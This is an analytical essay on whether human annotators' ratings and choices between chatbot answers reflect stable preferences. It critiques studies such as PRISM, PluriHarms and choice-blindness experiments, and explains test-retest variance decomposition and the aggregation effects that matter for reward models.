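The researchers also assigned the types largely by subject. The two scores for the geocache answer could come from someone who had no preference, misread the answer or entered the wrong score by accident, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which. So the researchers asked whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about such an answer. They decided that nobody could have one about a reply to "Hello", so they classed all 18 cases of this kind as non-attitudes. The neat pattern in the table therefore reflects the researchers'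 reasoning at least as much as what the annotators thought.

Greetings are also likely to be overrepresented, because a model will often produce the same reply to "Hello" twice but rarely the same paragraph about abortion. Only four of the 44 cases involve contested values, so this part of the study provides little evidence about the judgments that most worry Ghafouri and colleagues.

### Did the annotators score these answers at different times?

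Ghafouri and colleagues treat the 44 pairs as ratings from different occasions, but the design of PRISM makes this doubtful. Several of the messages come from the middle of a conversation, such as "I disagree. Anyone who leads an insurrection can't be a good person." Hardly anyone would type that in two separate conversations and get exactly the same reply from the same model. However, the model gave two answers to each message after the first, and sometimes the two would have been identical. The annotator would then have scored two copies of the same text at once.

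If so, many of these gaps don't come from views changing over time. An annotator who sees two identical answers may think she has to pick a winner, or may move one slider and ignore the other. Four of the nine PRISM examples that Ghafouri and colleagues print include a score of exactly 50, which would make sense if the sliders started in the middle and some people left one there. But if the same model gave all three replies, the three scores for "Hello" can't all come from one screen, because that model never gave more than two replies at a time.

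Even when an annotator scored the same answer on different screens, the answers beside it were probably different. PRISM participants scored each opening answer beside up to three others, and the comparison can change the score, as it did with Hsee's political candidates. The same greeting might get 100 next to a refusal and 50 next to a warmer greeting. Kirk and colleagues hid the numbers partly so that people wouldn't base their scores in one conversation on those in another, but people could still compare the answers in front of them. The researchers expected some noise in each person's scores, since placing an answer on a scale is harder than choosing between two.

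An annotator whose score for an answer depends on the other answers shown with it could still have a stable ranking. For example, she might always prefer a warm greeting to a plain one and a plain one to a refusal, and a reward model trained on her choices would then have no contradictions in its training data.

### The same request in different words

PluriHarms avoids the problem of rival answers because annotators scored the harm of each prompt separately. Ghafouri and colleagues judged three of the seven similar pairs to be equivalent. In one pair, both prompts are requests for a way to push a nuclear reactor past its safety limits. The first involves overriding the boron controls and ignoring alarms, and the second involves maximising power by changing boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown. One annotator scored the first prompt 100 and the second 0.

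Most people were much more consistent than that. Across the three equivalent pairs, 70.8% of the scores were within 15 points of each other, and 16.7% were more than 30 points apart. The average scores suggest that these large gaps have different causes:

| Pair | Average score, first wording | Average score, second wording | More than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degrees held by Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
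| Reverse-engineering an app to find weaknesses | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Manipulating a reactor | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

The reactor scores fell by 15 points on average, so the wording probably mattered. "Ignoring alarms" sounds dangerous to anybody, but "maximise power output" could sound like ordinary engineering to a rater who doesn't know what boron does in a reactor. That rater would be judging the prompt by its wording, much as people judged the Monetary Control Act by its name. They may be sure that helping someone cause a nuclear accident is harmful, but not realise that the second prompt asks for that.

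With the app, nearly as many people gave very different scores, but the averages barely moved, so the wording didn't push people in a common direction. Either different people were put off by different versions, or their scores would have varied anyway. To find out, researchers would have to show people the same wording twice and check whether their scores differ less than they do between two wordings. PluriHarms has no such repeats, so the 16.7% combines the effect of wording with ordinary noise.

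One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and three pairs are limited evidence for a general claim. Ghafouri and colleagues also surveyed 15 people using two pairs. They report an average shift of 17.7 points, but also that only about 13% of participants ever shifted by 15 points or more. These results are hard to reconcile, and with so few participants, neither adds much evidence.

### Are inconsistent annotators more lenient?

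If inconsistency were random, it might cancel out when developers combine many people's judgments. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that it doesn't, because inconsistent annotators are more permissive. To show this, they grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as self-harm or privacy and calculated an *inconsistency ratio* for each annotator and theme:

$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of her scores within the theme}}{\text{expected variance of as many of her scores picked at random}}$$

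A ratio near 1 means that an annotator's scores vary as much within the theme as they do in a random selection, which the researchers take as a sign of weak or absent preferences. A ratio near 0 means that she scores everything in the theme about the same. Annotators with ratios below the median gave harm scores 13 points higher on average than those above it, and the correlation between ratio and average score was −0.65.

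But the ratio measures how much a person's scores differ between prompts on one theme. It doesn't compare two answers to the same question. Li and colleagues chose the prompts to range from mild to severe, so a careful rater should give them different scores.

Suppose annotators score five prompts about weapons and five about school records, with each set running from mild to severe. The first annotator carefully scores both sets 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. The second gives every weapons prompt 100 and every school prompt 50. The first annotator's ratio is about 1.1, so she appears to have no preferences at all. The second annotator's ratio is 0, which looks like perfect consistency, and her average score is also higher, at 75 compared with 60. Both might give exactly the same scores if they rated the prompts again next week.

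Dividing by each person's usual variance was meant to adjust for people who use only part of the scale. This works for someone whose scores all fall between 90 and 100, but not for someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 and a few plainly harmless prompts close to 0. The harmless prompts mostly fall outside the harm themes, so her scores within a theme hardly vary. A random selection will sometimes include a harmless prompt, which makes the denominator much larger. She therefore gets a low ratio because she finds nearly everything very harmful, and part of the correlation with severity results from how the ratio is calculated.

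Their statistical model of the ratios also fits this reading. Differences between themes accounted for more than four times as much variance as differences between annotators, as one would expect if some themes contain a wider range of prompts. Age, politics, education and the other traits they tested barely predicted who had a high ratio.

The last claim in this part is that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The appendix describes a simulation that repeatedly drew five annotators and counted a score above 50 as a vote for "harmful". Drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The 18.6% seems to come from adding these two results, but no developer would apply both filters.

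Dropping half of the annotators at random would also change some verdicts, particularly in a dataset full of borderline prompts. Only changes beyond that number could count as an effect of inconsistency. Since the ratio partly measures severity, keeping the half with low ratios also means keeping stricter people, who will call more prompts harmful. The simulation does show that verdicts from five people depend on which five are asked.

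### Could it be carelessness or noise?

Ghafouri and colleagues consider the objection that their annotators just weren't paying attention. They reply that PluriHarms excluded people who failed attention checks, and that the remaining annotators scored the clear cases sensibly, yet some still rated equivalent prompts 100 points apart. For PRISM, they point to the link between subject and type, which inattention wouldn't explain.

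The reply about PluriHarms is partly convincing, but someone can pass a few checks without reading all 150 prompts carefully, and one lapse is enough to produce a 100-point gap. The reply about PRISM is weak because the researchers used the subject to decide the type.

Another objection is that reward models already allow for noise, so developers could extend the noise model to cover these problems. Ghafouri and colleagues are sympathetic, but answer that the errors they have in mind are systematic and depend on the wording or design of the task, so a model of random noise won't remove them. If most annotators react to the word "alarms", asking more annotators will only measure that reaction more precisely. The reactor pair supports this, but the app pair, where the averages hardly moved, looks more like noise that averaging removes.

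They also ask why models trained this way work so well if the data are so poor. The problems might be harmless in ordinary use, the models might learn the robust patterns in spite of them, or the people who evaluate the models might make the same mistakes as those who supplied the training data. They don't settle this question, or how common non-attitudes are in real training data. They claim only that some answers aren't preferences and that developers should check for this before deciding how to combine answers. Their data support the first claim but don't establish what percentage of answers it applies to.

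### Defending a choice one didn't make

In the original 2005 choice blindness experiment, psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues had people choose between two photographs of faces. They then secretly swapped the photographs and asked people to explain their choice. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. In the other cases, many explained in detail why they had picked a face they had rejected. In a later survey on moral issues, people noticed between a third and a half of the swaps, and some defended the opposite of the view they had just expressed.

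Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, adapted the experiment to AI answers. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of answers from a public RLHF dataset. After some choices, they saw a new page with one answer under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and were asked to justify the choice. Four times per person, the page showed the answer they had rejected. Participants did not object to 182 of these 200 swaps (91%), and 39 of the 50 people objected to none.

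One participant had preferred an answer that explained why people call Lucifer the morning star by linking the name to Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which said that Lucifer is itself a planet, and the participant praised it for being "specific and accurate".

That example is not typical. Wu used AI models to trace what each justification referred to:

| What the justification referred to | Number of swaps |
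|---|---|
| The swap itself | 18 |
| The answer the person had really chosen | 69 |
| The answer now on the screen | 42 |
| Neither, for example "Good response. I like it" | 71 |

Among the justifications that mentioned specific content but didn't object, 62% described the answer the person had originally chosen. These people had apparently remembered their reasons and not looked closely at the page. Nine others never objected during the task but described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards. Some may have noticed but chosen not to object because the website was paying them, so 91% probably overestimates the share of swaps people missed.

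Someone who doesn't notice a swap either doesn't firmly remember which answer she chose or doesn't check. Such failures also show that a fluent justification is poor evidence of why someone made a choice. This matters for datasets such as HelpSteer3-Preference, whose annotators had to explain each verdict.

The swap experiment doesn't show that the original choice was arbitrary. A person can pick the better of two answers for a good reason, forget it within seconds because she has 19 more pairs to judge, and then believe a page that misreports her choice. If she saw the pair again, she might well make the same choice. Wu didn't test this, and lists test-retest studies as future work. The swaps also happen after the first choice, so they don't change it. In ordinary annotation, the label records that choice before anyone writes a justification, and no one swaps the answers.

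The two answers in each pair may also have been unusually close in quality. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. If they saw little difference between two answers, they had little reason to remember which one they picked.

A more worrying possibility is that swaps change what people prefer. Wu cites follow-up studies by Johansson, Hall and their colleagues in which people's later choices between faces shifted towards the ones they wrongly believed they had chosen, and in which reversed answers on political issues changed how people intended to vote. As in the anchoring experiments, people seem to take their earlier answers as a guide to later ones, here even answers they never gave. (Wu also ran experiments with AI judges and with reward models trained on swapped labels.)

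### When scores and choices conflict

Preference reversals occur with AI answers too. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, compared scores for individual answers with direct choices between the same answers, and found that the two conflicted about 60% of the time. Some of these conflicts may involve ties, since an annotator can give two answers the same score and still prefer one when made to choose. But part of the difference was systematic, with annotators favoring answers packed with information when they scored them individually and accurate answers when they compared two side by side.

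In PRISM, Kirk and colleagues asked participants before their conversations how important it was to them that a model be factual, creative, safe and so on. After each conversation, participants said how much the same qualities had mattered in their choice of model. The two sets of answers were only weakly correlated. What the conversation was about may explain some of this, because someone who values factual accuracy has little use for it when asking for a poem. But a model trained on people's stated principles would probably differ from one trained on their choices.

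### Asking the same annotators again

The most direct way to test the stability of these judgments is to ask the same people again. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie and colleagues (2023) reviewed research on language data and found that researchers rarely report how often annotators agree with themselves. When they tested this on four text-labelling tasks, annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time. None of the tasks involved choosing between a chatbot's answers.

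*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small retest of such choices. The researchers studied whether people like it when a chatbot uses what it remembers about them. Participants compared two answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. They could call either answer much better or slightly better, or say the two were about the same. Ten participants returned three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

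| First judgment | Preferred the same answer again |
|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 (73.9%) |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) |

These people were judging answers to their own questions, so they had more reason to hold a real preference than someone paid to compare answers to a stranger's questions. They still did not repeat about a third of their choices.

Someone who answered at random would pick the original side again less than 50% of the time, because participants could also switch to "about the same". They chose that answer 18% of the time in the main study, and with the same share of ties, random answers would match the original side about 41% of the time. The 58.6% is above that, so the slight preferences probably contained some information. With so few comparisons, the gap between slight and strong preferences could be due to chance, although it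 fits what the kidney studies found about close calls.

The researchers responded by testing their reward model only on the strong preferences, which left 291 comparisons. This makes the data cleaner but removes the close calls, which are the most informative comparisons. Most developers instead discard the strength ratings, so a slight preference with a 59% chance of recurring counts as much as a strong one in training the reward model.

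## How can lasting disagreement between people be told apart from unstable answers?

Suppose a developer asks 100 annotators whether a chatbot's joke about a politician is acceptable, and 60 say yes. Very different populations could produce this result:

| Population | Say yes | Give the same answer when asked again |
|---|---|---|
| Settled: 60 people always say yes and 40 always say no | 60% | 100% |
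| Wavering: everyone says yes with a probability of 0.6 | 60% | 52% |
| Mostly guessing: 20 people always say yes and 80 toss a coin | 60% | 60% |

The 52% is the chance of two yeses plus the chance of two noes ($0.6^2 + 0.4^2$). The 60% in the last row is the 20 convinced people plus half of the other 80.

These populations call for different decisions. If people are settled, the developer has to choose whose view prevails or give different people different chatbots. If everyone is wavering, different chatbots would suit nobody better. If most people are guessing, only 20 have a view, and all 20 approve of the joke. The developer can't tell which is the case from one round of answers, however many annotators take part. A second round immediately identifies the settled population, but telling the other two apart, at 52% and 60%, with reasonable confidence would take about 300 people.

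### Splitting a rating into its parts

Statisticians often treat a rating as a sum:

$$y_{ijt} = \mu + a_j + b_i + c_{ij} + e_{ijt}$$

Here $y_{ijt}$ is person $i$'s rating of item $j$ on occasion $t$, and $\mu$ is the average of all ratings. The item term $a_j$ is how far people in general rate item $j$ above or below that average. The person term $b_i$ is how strict or generous person $i$ is across all items. The person-by-item term $c_{ij}$ is that person's lasting reaction to that item, and $e_{ijt}$ is whatever was different on that occasion.

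For example, suppose an annotator scores a request for help with picking locks at 70 on a 100-point scale of harm. The overall average is 50, and people on average score this request 5 points higher. She is strict and adds 8 points to everything. She adds another 10 to this request because a burglar once broke into her home, and takes off 3 because she is in a good mood today.

If an annotator rates a request only once, a researcher can't separate her lasting disagreement about it from passing variation in her answers. If 7 points remain after subtracting the average, the request's effect and her strictness, they could be a lasting difference of 10 and a passing one of −3, or no lasting difference and a passing one of 7.

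Having the same people rate the same items a second time separates lasting disagreement from unstable answers, at least on average over many people and items. Only the passing error $e$ changes between the two ratings. Since each rating has its own passing error, the mean squared difference between the ratings is twice the variance of $e$.

Suppose different people's ratings of the same item have a variance of 400. When people rate an item again, the mean squared difference from their first rating is 300. Half of that, 150, is the variance due to unstable answers, and the remaining 250 comes from lasting differences between people. If annotators' averages over a large number of items have a variance of 100, then differences in overall strictness account for 100 of the 250, and lasting differences in how people react to particular items account for the other 150.

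Strictness matters less when annotators choose between two answers. Someone who adds 8 points to everything adds 8 to both, so her choice stays the same.

The calculation also works for yes-or-no questions if yes counts as 1 and no as 0. Answers about the joke then have a variance of 0.24 (0.6 × 0.4) in all three populations, and the unstable part is half the share of people who switch answers. That makes the unstable part 0 for the settled population, 0.24 for the wavering one and 0.20 for the one that is mostly guessing. Lasting differences therefore make up 100%, 0% and 17% of the variance, respectively.

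The 17% differs from the share of people who have a view, which is 20%. As with Converse's interviews, other mixtures of people would produce the same figures.

In their 2021 book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call differences in strictness *level noise*, lasting reactions to particular cases *stable pattern noise*, and passing variation *occasion noise*. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making*, a review that uses their terms, groups all three under *system noise*, the variability in how an institution judges the same case. A hospital has good reason to reduce all three, since a diagnosis shouldn't depend on which doctor is on duty. But when annotators judge a political joke, stable pattern noise may be value pluralism, in which case a developer who removes it also removes some people's values.

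### Asking the same people twice

Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan, in *Decomposing Public Opinion Variation into Ideology, Idiosyncrasy, and Instability* (2018), divided up Americans' political opinions in much this way. They used 13 policy questions from a survey by the political scientist David Broockman. In January 2014, 1,137 people took part, and 513 of them answered again about six weeks later. The model for each answer was

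$$y^*_{ijt} = \beta_j\theta_i + \nu_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ijt}$$

where $\theta_i$ is a person's position on a single ideological scale and $\beta_j$ is how strongly that position predicts answers on issue $j$. The term $\nu_{ij}$ is *idiosyncrasy*, a stable view on one issue that the person's ideology doesn't predict, such as a conservative's lasting support for legal marijuana. Everything that changed between the two surveys goes into $\varepsilon_{ijt}$, or *instability*.

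On average, ideology accounted for 14% of the variation, idiosyncrasy for 42% and instability for 45% (rounded). Instability averaged 51% among people who knew less about politics and 38% among those who knew more. It was highest for opinions about unions.

When Lauderdale and colleagues used only the first survey, they got nearly the same figure for ideology but could no longer separate idiosyncrasy from instability. A researcher with one round of answers who treated everything ideology didn't predict as noise would have dismissed three quarters of the lasting disagreement in this data.

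People were also more consistent about the direction they wanted policy to move than about how far it should go. When the researchers merged the answer options so that only direction counted, ideology's share rose from 14% to 20%, and instability's share fell by the same amount.

For annotators, the closest equivalent is the retest by Abercrombie and colleagues, in which people changed about a quarter of their labels after two weeks. The researchers also measured how often different people disagreed. Two people's labels can differ for lasting or passing reasons, but one person's two labels differ only for passing ones, if nobody has really changed their mind. Dividing the second rate by the first therefore gives the unstable share of the disagreement, which the last column shows:

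| Task | Two people disagree | One person changes their label | Unstable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this text offensive? | 31.7% | 25.6% | 81% |
| Is it positive, negative or objective? | 36.4% | 30.8% | 85% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 41.4% | 27.4% | 66% |
| Does this expression refer to something? | 23.8% | 19.5% | 82% |
| All four | 33.3% | 25.8% | 77% |

By this estimate, over three quarters of what looks like disagreement between people also appears within each person's own answers. This holds even for offensiveness, which is surprising because researchers usually expect people's values to shape such judgments. But only 16 annotators completed both rounds, and each task had only 50 items, chosen because earlier annotators had disagreed about them. The differences between tasks may not hold up in a larger study.

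Disagreement about who should get a kidney looks more lasting. On the pair of patients that split Boerstler and colleagues' participants 53 to 47, two randomly chosen people would disagree about 50% of the time. The average participant made their usual choice 86% of the time, so two choices by the same person would differ between 14% and 24% of the time, depending on how evenly the wavering is spread across participants. Instability therefore accounts for about 30% to 50% of the disagreement on that pair, and lasting differences between people account for the rest.

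### Can one round be enough?

Most preference datasets don't include repeat judgments by the same person, so researchers have looked for other ways to tell whether a disagreement reflects people's real views. Zhang and colleagues studied diverging preferences in two datasets: MultiPref, which has four annotators per comparison, and HelpSteer2, which has three to five. They counted a comparison as diverging if annotators preferred different answers, unless all of them had only slight preferences or saw a tie. Preferences diverged in 39% of comparisons in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

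The researchers then read samples of these comparisons and sorted the likely causes of disagreement into ten categories. A comparison could have several causes. The most common, the length or detail of the answers, appeared in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Prompts that could reasonably mean two things played a part in about a fifth. Errors in the answers, which annotators can overlook or weigh differently, contributed to 14% and 24% respectively. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from "individual predilections" rather than annotators' mistakes.

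They may be right, but they report no repeat judgments by the same annotators. Suppose all four annotators have the same preference on every comparison, and each independently picks the wrong answer 10% of the time. They will fail to agree on 34% of comparisons ($1 - 0.9^4 - 0.1^4$), which is not far below 39%. The match is loose because the real annotators could also choose a tie. Such mistakes are less likely to explain the 11% of MultiPref comparisons and 15% of HelpSteer2 comparisons where annotators strongly preferred opposite answers.

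Researchers can't settle the question by reading the examples either. If one answer has 356 words and the other has 53, annotators may plausibly disagree because of length, but the person who chose the short answer might choose the long one next week. Abercrombie and colleagues had two trained researchers read the items from their retest and mark each as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement ranged from 0.02 to 0.47, depending on the task. Even after the two resolved their differences, their labels had no clear relation to how much the annotators had disagreed with each other or changed their own answers. The researchers who sorted causes of disagreement for Zhang and colleagues agreed more, at nearly 0.6, but they were identifying only possible causes.

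Some researchers let annotators choose more than one label when they are torn. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) reports that 83% of responses contained a single label, and concludes that much of the variation comes from differences between people rather than uncertainty within them. But a single label only shows that the annotator seemed sure at the time. People can be sure of an answer and later be just as sure of the opposite, like the teacher who wanted more government spending in May and less in June.

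Patterns across different items are better evidence. The 189 people who annotated MultiPref judged about 225 comparisons each. If someone chooses the shorter answer in nearly all of them, she has a lasting taste for brevity, even though she never saw the same comparison twice. In a method called judgment analysis, researchers describe every case by its features and estimate how much weight each judge gives to each feature. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021) treat the part of a person's judgments that the features explain as stable pattern noise, and the rest as occasion noise. But the rest may also contain lasting reactions to features nobody recorded. An annotator who always marks down answers with exclamation points will look erratic if the researchers measured only length and tone.

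Another method is to look for disagreement between groups of annotators. *NUTMEG* (2025) presents a statistical model that estimates each annotator's competence and allows different groups to have different correct labels. If most older annotators call a joke offensive and most younger ones don't, they probably aren't guessing, because guesses wouldn't vary with age. But the model may rate someone as incompetent because her lasting views differ from her group's. In Lauderdale and colleagues' data, idiosyncratic views accounted for three times as much variation as ideology, so a method that relies on groups could miss most of the lasting disagreement.

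### Letting annotators review their own labels

Annotators can also review their answers and say which ones they still stand by. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VARIERR NLI*, had four people label 500 pairs of sentences by whether the second sentence was true given the first (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). The annotators could choose more than one label and explained each in a sentence. At least a month later, they saw everyone's labels and explanations, including their own, without names, and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label.

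In one case, according to the first sentence, newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each. According to the second, they can cost as much as $5. One annotator labeled the pair a contradiction because the text mentions cents and not dollars. On review, she rejected this explanation, presumably because a low minimum price doesn't rule out a high maximum. Two of her three colleagues accepted her explanation.

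Overall, annotators stood by 89% of their own explanations. Agreement between them, where 1 is again perfect, changed as follows:

| Labels included | Agreement | Different labels per item |
|---|---|---|
| All original labels | 0.35 | 1.76 |
| Those their authors still accepted | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Those most of the other annotators accepted | 0.69 | 1.28 |

Agreement rose from 0.35 to 0.50 when annotators withdrew their own labels, so the mistakes they recognised account for a little under a quarter of the original disagreement. The further rise to 0.69 is less informative, because removing the labels that most colleagues reject will raise agreement even if the people who chose them have good reasons and would choose them again.

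The review also doesn't test whether annotators would repeat their answers. They saw their colleagues' explanations, which could have changed their minds. Accepting an explanation is also easier than choosing the label it supports. If two annotators who chose different labels each find both labels sensible, either might have chosen the other label on another day.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) uses these reviews to test whether annotators share one truth or have individual ones. It divides the variation in labels into parts due to the difficulty of the item, each annotator's general tendencies, situational noise such as tiredness, and lasting differences in how people interpret a particular item. For example, one annotator might always find "You're being ridiculous" offensive while another never does. Both can be right only if the correct label can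 differ between annotators.

The test looks at which explanations each reviewer accepts:

$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{accept}) = \alpha + \text{author} + \text{reviewer} + \text{item} + \text{author-reviewer pair}$$

According to Chew and colleagues, if there is one shared truth, most of the variance should come from items, because some items are hard for everyone. If truths are individual, the variance should come mainly from authors and from pairs, because some pairs of people consistently accept each other's reasoning and others consistently don't.

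They found variances of 1.16 for reviewers, 0.94 for items, 0.23 for pairs and 0.02 for authors. They conclude that individual truths describe the data better, but the results don't fit that description well. Under it, the item variance should be much smaller than the pair and author variances, yet it is about four times the pair variance and far larger than the author variance. The reviewer variance, the largest of the four, may only mean that some reviewers reject more explanations of every kind. Four of the 16 pairs are also people reviewing their own work. If people are kinder to themselves, that would add to the pair variance even if everybody interpreted the sentences the same way.

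Their other evidence is that some of the four annotators rejected their own earlier explanations much more often than others did, while the item made almost no difference. Different interpretations could explain this, but so could some annotators admitting mistakes more readily than others.

The study doesn't measure instability directly, because nobody labelled the sentences again. Chew and colleagues instead estimated variation within a person by scoring each original label twice, once by whether it matched the consensus and once by also taking the explanation into account. They acknowledge that shared shortcuts or training could also make pairs of annotators agree, and they recommend that future projects collect repeated judgments.

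### When a second answer misleads

Repeated judgments can also mislead, because annotators who remember their first answer may give it again. In the example with a mean squared difference of 300, if a third of the second ratings were copied from memory, the difference would fall to 200, and the unstable part of the variance would seem to be 100 instead of 150. Abercrombie and colleagues found few papers on language processing that reported such retests, and most of those that gave enough detail had repeated the items within the same session. Two of the papers compared different intervals, ranging from minutes to a month, and found that consistency fell as the interval grew.

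Longer gaps between surveys give people more time to really change their minds, which can look like instability. With only two surveys, Lauderdale and colleagues couldn't separate real changes of mind from unstable answers. They suggest using more rounds and checking, as Converse did, whether answers differ more over longer gaps, but fading memory produces the same pattern. Researchers can reduce this problem by making even the shortest gap long enough for people to forget their answers.

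The variance model also assumes that one person's passing errors are independent of another's. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators scored how subjective 250 texts were and later scored them again. Their second scores correlated with each other at 0.68, more strongly than either annotator's second scores correlated with their own first scores. The annotators may have reached a shared understanding of the task between rounds, in which case much of the apparent instability was learning. But the researchers seem to have picked texts partly by how far apart the two annotators' first scores were. Large gaps are more likely where one of those scores contained a passing error, so this selection makes annotators look less consistent with themselves than they usually are. To estimate instability in a whole dataset, developers should have annotators rescore a random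 sample of items.

As the anchoring experiments suggest, even consistent answers don't prove that a view existed beforehand.

### The same word, different questions

Repeating a question also doesn't reveal whether people interpret it differently. Suppose a user writes that her father has died and asks what to do next. One answer lists the documents she will need, and the other offers sympathy and suggests calling a friend. Asked which is more helpful, an annotator who takes "helpful" to mean informative chooses the list, and one who takes it to mean comforting chooses the sympathy. Each would make the same choice again next month, so their disagreement counts as lasting in the variance model, just like Ruth and Karl's over the cycle lane. But if asked which answer is more informative, both would probably pick the list.

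This is *measurement non-invariance*, where one question measures different things in different people. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that it needs a different remedy from disagreement over values. Developers might personalise the model if people's values differ, but they should fix the question if people only understood it differently.

One tool they recommend is *differential item functioning*, a method from educational testing. Suppose a maths test includes a problem about cricket scores, and British pupils solve it more often than American pupils. The British pupils might be better at maths, or they might just know more about cricket. To find out, researchers compare British and American pupils who did equally well on the rest of the test. If the gap remains, the problem is probably measuring something besides maths.

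With annotators, researchers could ask nurses and programmers to mark 20 chatbot answers as helpful or unhelpful. Nurses might approve of more answers overall, so the researchers compare only nurses and programmers who approved of, for example, 12 of the other 19. If 70% of these nurses and 40% of these programmers call the sympathetic answer helpful, the nurses' odds are 3.5 times as high, and general generosity can't explain the gap. To use everyone's answers at once, researchers can fit

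$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \alpha + \beta s + \gamma g$$

where $P$ is the chance that a person calls this answer helpful, $s$ is how many of the other answers they approved of, and $g$ is 1 for nurses and 0 for programmers. If $\gamma$ is zero, the item works the same way in both groups. In the example, it is $\ln 3.5$, or about 1.25.

The test needs groups to compare. If half of the nurses read "helpful" one way and half the other, and the programmers are divided in the same way, $\gamma$ will be zero and the test will miss the problem. Most of the items must also work the same way for everyone. Otherwise, two people who each approved of 12 answers may have used different standards, so matching them on that number may not make them comparable.

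The test is also harder to interpret for values than for maths. Exam writers know they don't want a maths question to measure knowledge of cricket. But a nurse might call the sympathetic answer more helpful because she understands the word differently, or because she believes a grieving person needs comfort more than a list. The second reason is a value, but $\gamma$ is the same in both cases. Ghafouri and colleagues also suggest interviewing annotators about how they understand the criteria. Researchers could ask separately which answer is more informative, which is more comforting, and which quality matters more to this user. If the nurses and programmers agree on the first two questions but still disagree on the third, their disagreement doesn't come from understanding "helpful" differently.

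## What does a reward model learn when some of the answers are unstable?

Developers rarely retest annotators, so unstable answers go into a reward model's training data alongside firm ones. This might do no harm if people without a view guess at random, because their guesses should roughly cancel and the total will still show which response the others prefer.

### When errors cancel

Political scientists call this the *miracle of aggregation*, and some have used it to defend public opinion against findings like Converse's. Page and Shapiro (1988), in *Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public*, grant that many individual opinions look shaky but argue that random errors and passing changes of mind cancel out across a large sample. They collected 1,128 policy questions that American surveys had asked more than once. On 58% of these, public opinion moved by less than six percentage points,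 roughly the smallest change that pollsters can distinguish from chance. Opinion swung back and forth on only 18% of 173 questions that surveys had asked often.

If everyone answered by tossing a coin, the totals would also be steady, but they would always be close to 50-50. Page and Shapiro point out that majorities are often lopsided and that opinions on related policies fit together. This rules out pure guessing, but not errors that many people make in the same direction. If everyone who had never heard of the Monetary Control Act supported it because of its name, support would be lopsided and steady.

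Bartels, in *The Irrational Electorate*, objects that real voters make the same errors, because millions of them misunderstand the same fact or see the same advertisement. He estimated how Americans would have voted in six presidential elections if they had been fully informed, using the votes of well-informed people with similar characteristics. Individual votes were about halfway between those informed choices and coin flips. The election totals were off by only three percentage points on average, so most of the errors cancelled. The remaining error mainly favoured incumbents. Caplan (2008), in *Majorities Against Utility*, is more pessimistic and argues that voters' errors tend to compound. But he also notes that a mild shared bias need not change the result when there are only two options.

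Suppose 100 annotators compare a short, accurate answer with a longer, vaguer one. Thirty of them reliably prefer the short answer, and the other 70 have no view.

| How the 70 choose | Votes for the short answer | Votes for the long answer | Reward gap in favour of the short answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| They toss a coin | 65 | 35 | 0.62 |
| They pick the longer answer 60% of the time | 58 | 42 | 0.32 |
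| They pick the longer answer 80% of the time | 44 | 56 | −0.24 |

The shorter answer wins if the 70 choose the longer one less than about 71% of the time, so Caplan's point holds in the middle row. But a reward model learns the size of the gap as well as its direction, and even this mild bias halves the gap.

In the last row, more annotators make things worse. If developers recruit at random from a large population like this one, a single annotator picks the longer answer 56% of the time. A majority of five picks it 61% of the time, a majority of 101 does so 89% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 almost always does. In 1785, the mathematician Condorcet published a theorem showing that larger groups are more likely to be right if people judge independently and each is right more than half the time. The reverse also holds, so larger groups are more likely to be wrong if each person is right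 less than half the time.

*Rational Public Opinion or its Manufacture?* also finds that polling errors fail to cancel when the form, wording and context of questions differ from survey to survey. Annotators have nearly the opposite problem, because they usually work with one layout and one set of instructions. If these favour a certain kind of answer, they do so in every comparison, and nothing offsets the effect.

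Even when random answers cancel out perfectly, the people with firm views decide the result. *Opinion Polls, Information Effects and Political Equality* reports that ill-informed people answer more randomly, so small groups with many well-informed members can sway the totals. Since well-informed people also tend to be affluent, polls can overstate support for conservative economic policies. *Information Effects in Collective Preferences* simulated how Americans would have answered in 1988 and 1992 if everyone had been equally well informed. The real public appeared more progressive than the simulated one on some issues and more conservative on others. In *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics*, Althaus attributes such distortions mainly to the public's limited and uneven knowledge, not to the survey method.

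Whether this is a problem for annotation depends on the subject. It is good that the other annotators' guesses cancel out if the 30 people with a firm view about a medical answer are the ones who know some medicine. But if the 30 with a firm view about a political joke are the strongest partisans, the reward model will learn their taste.

### Is a 60-40 split a weak preference?

If 60% of judgments favour one answer, the Bradley-Terry formula gives it a lead of $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or 0.405. In the example of the joke about a politician, the lead is 0.405 whether people are settled, wavering or mostly guessing. It would also be 0.405 if nobody had a view and each person picked the longer answer 60% of the time.

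One defence of using such data comes from *random utility* models in economics, which assume that each option has some underlying worth to a person, plus a part that varies from one occasion to the next. If so, someone who chooses A 75% of the time has a real but weak preference for A, and a reward gap of 1.10 describes it correctly.

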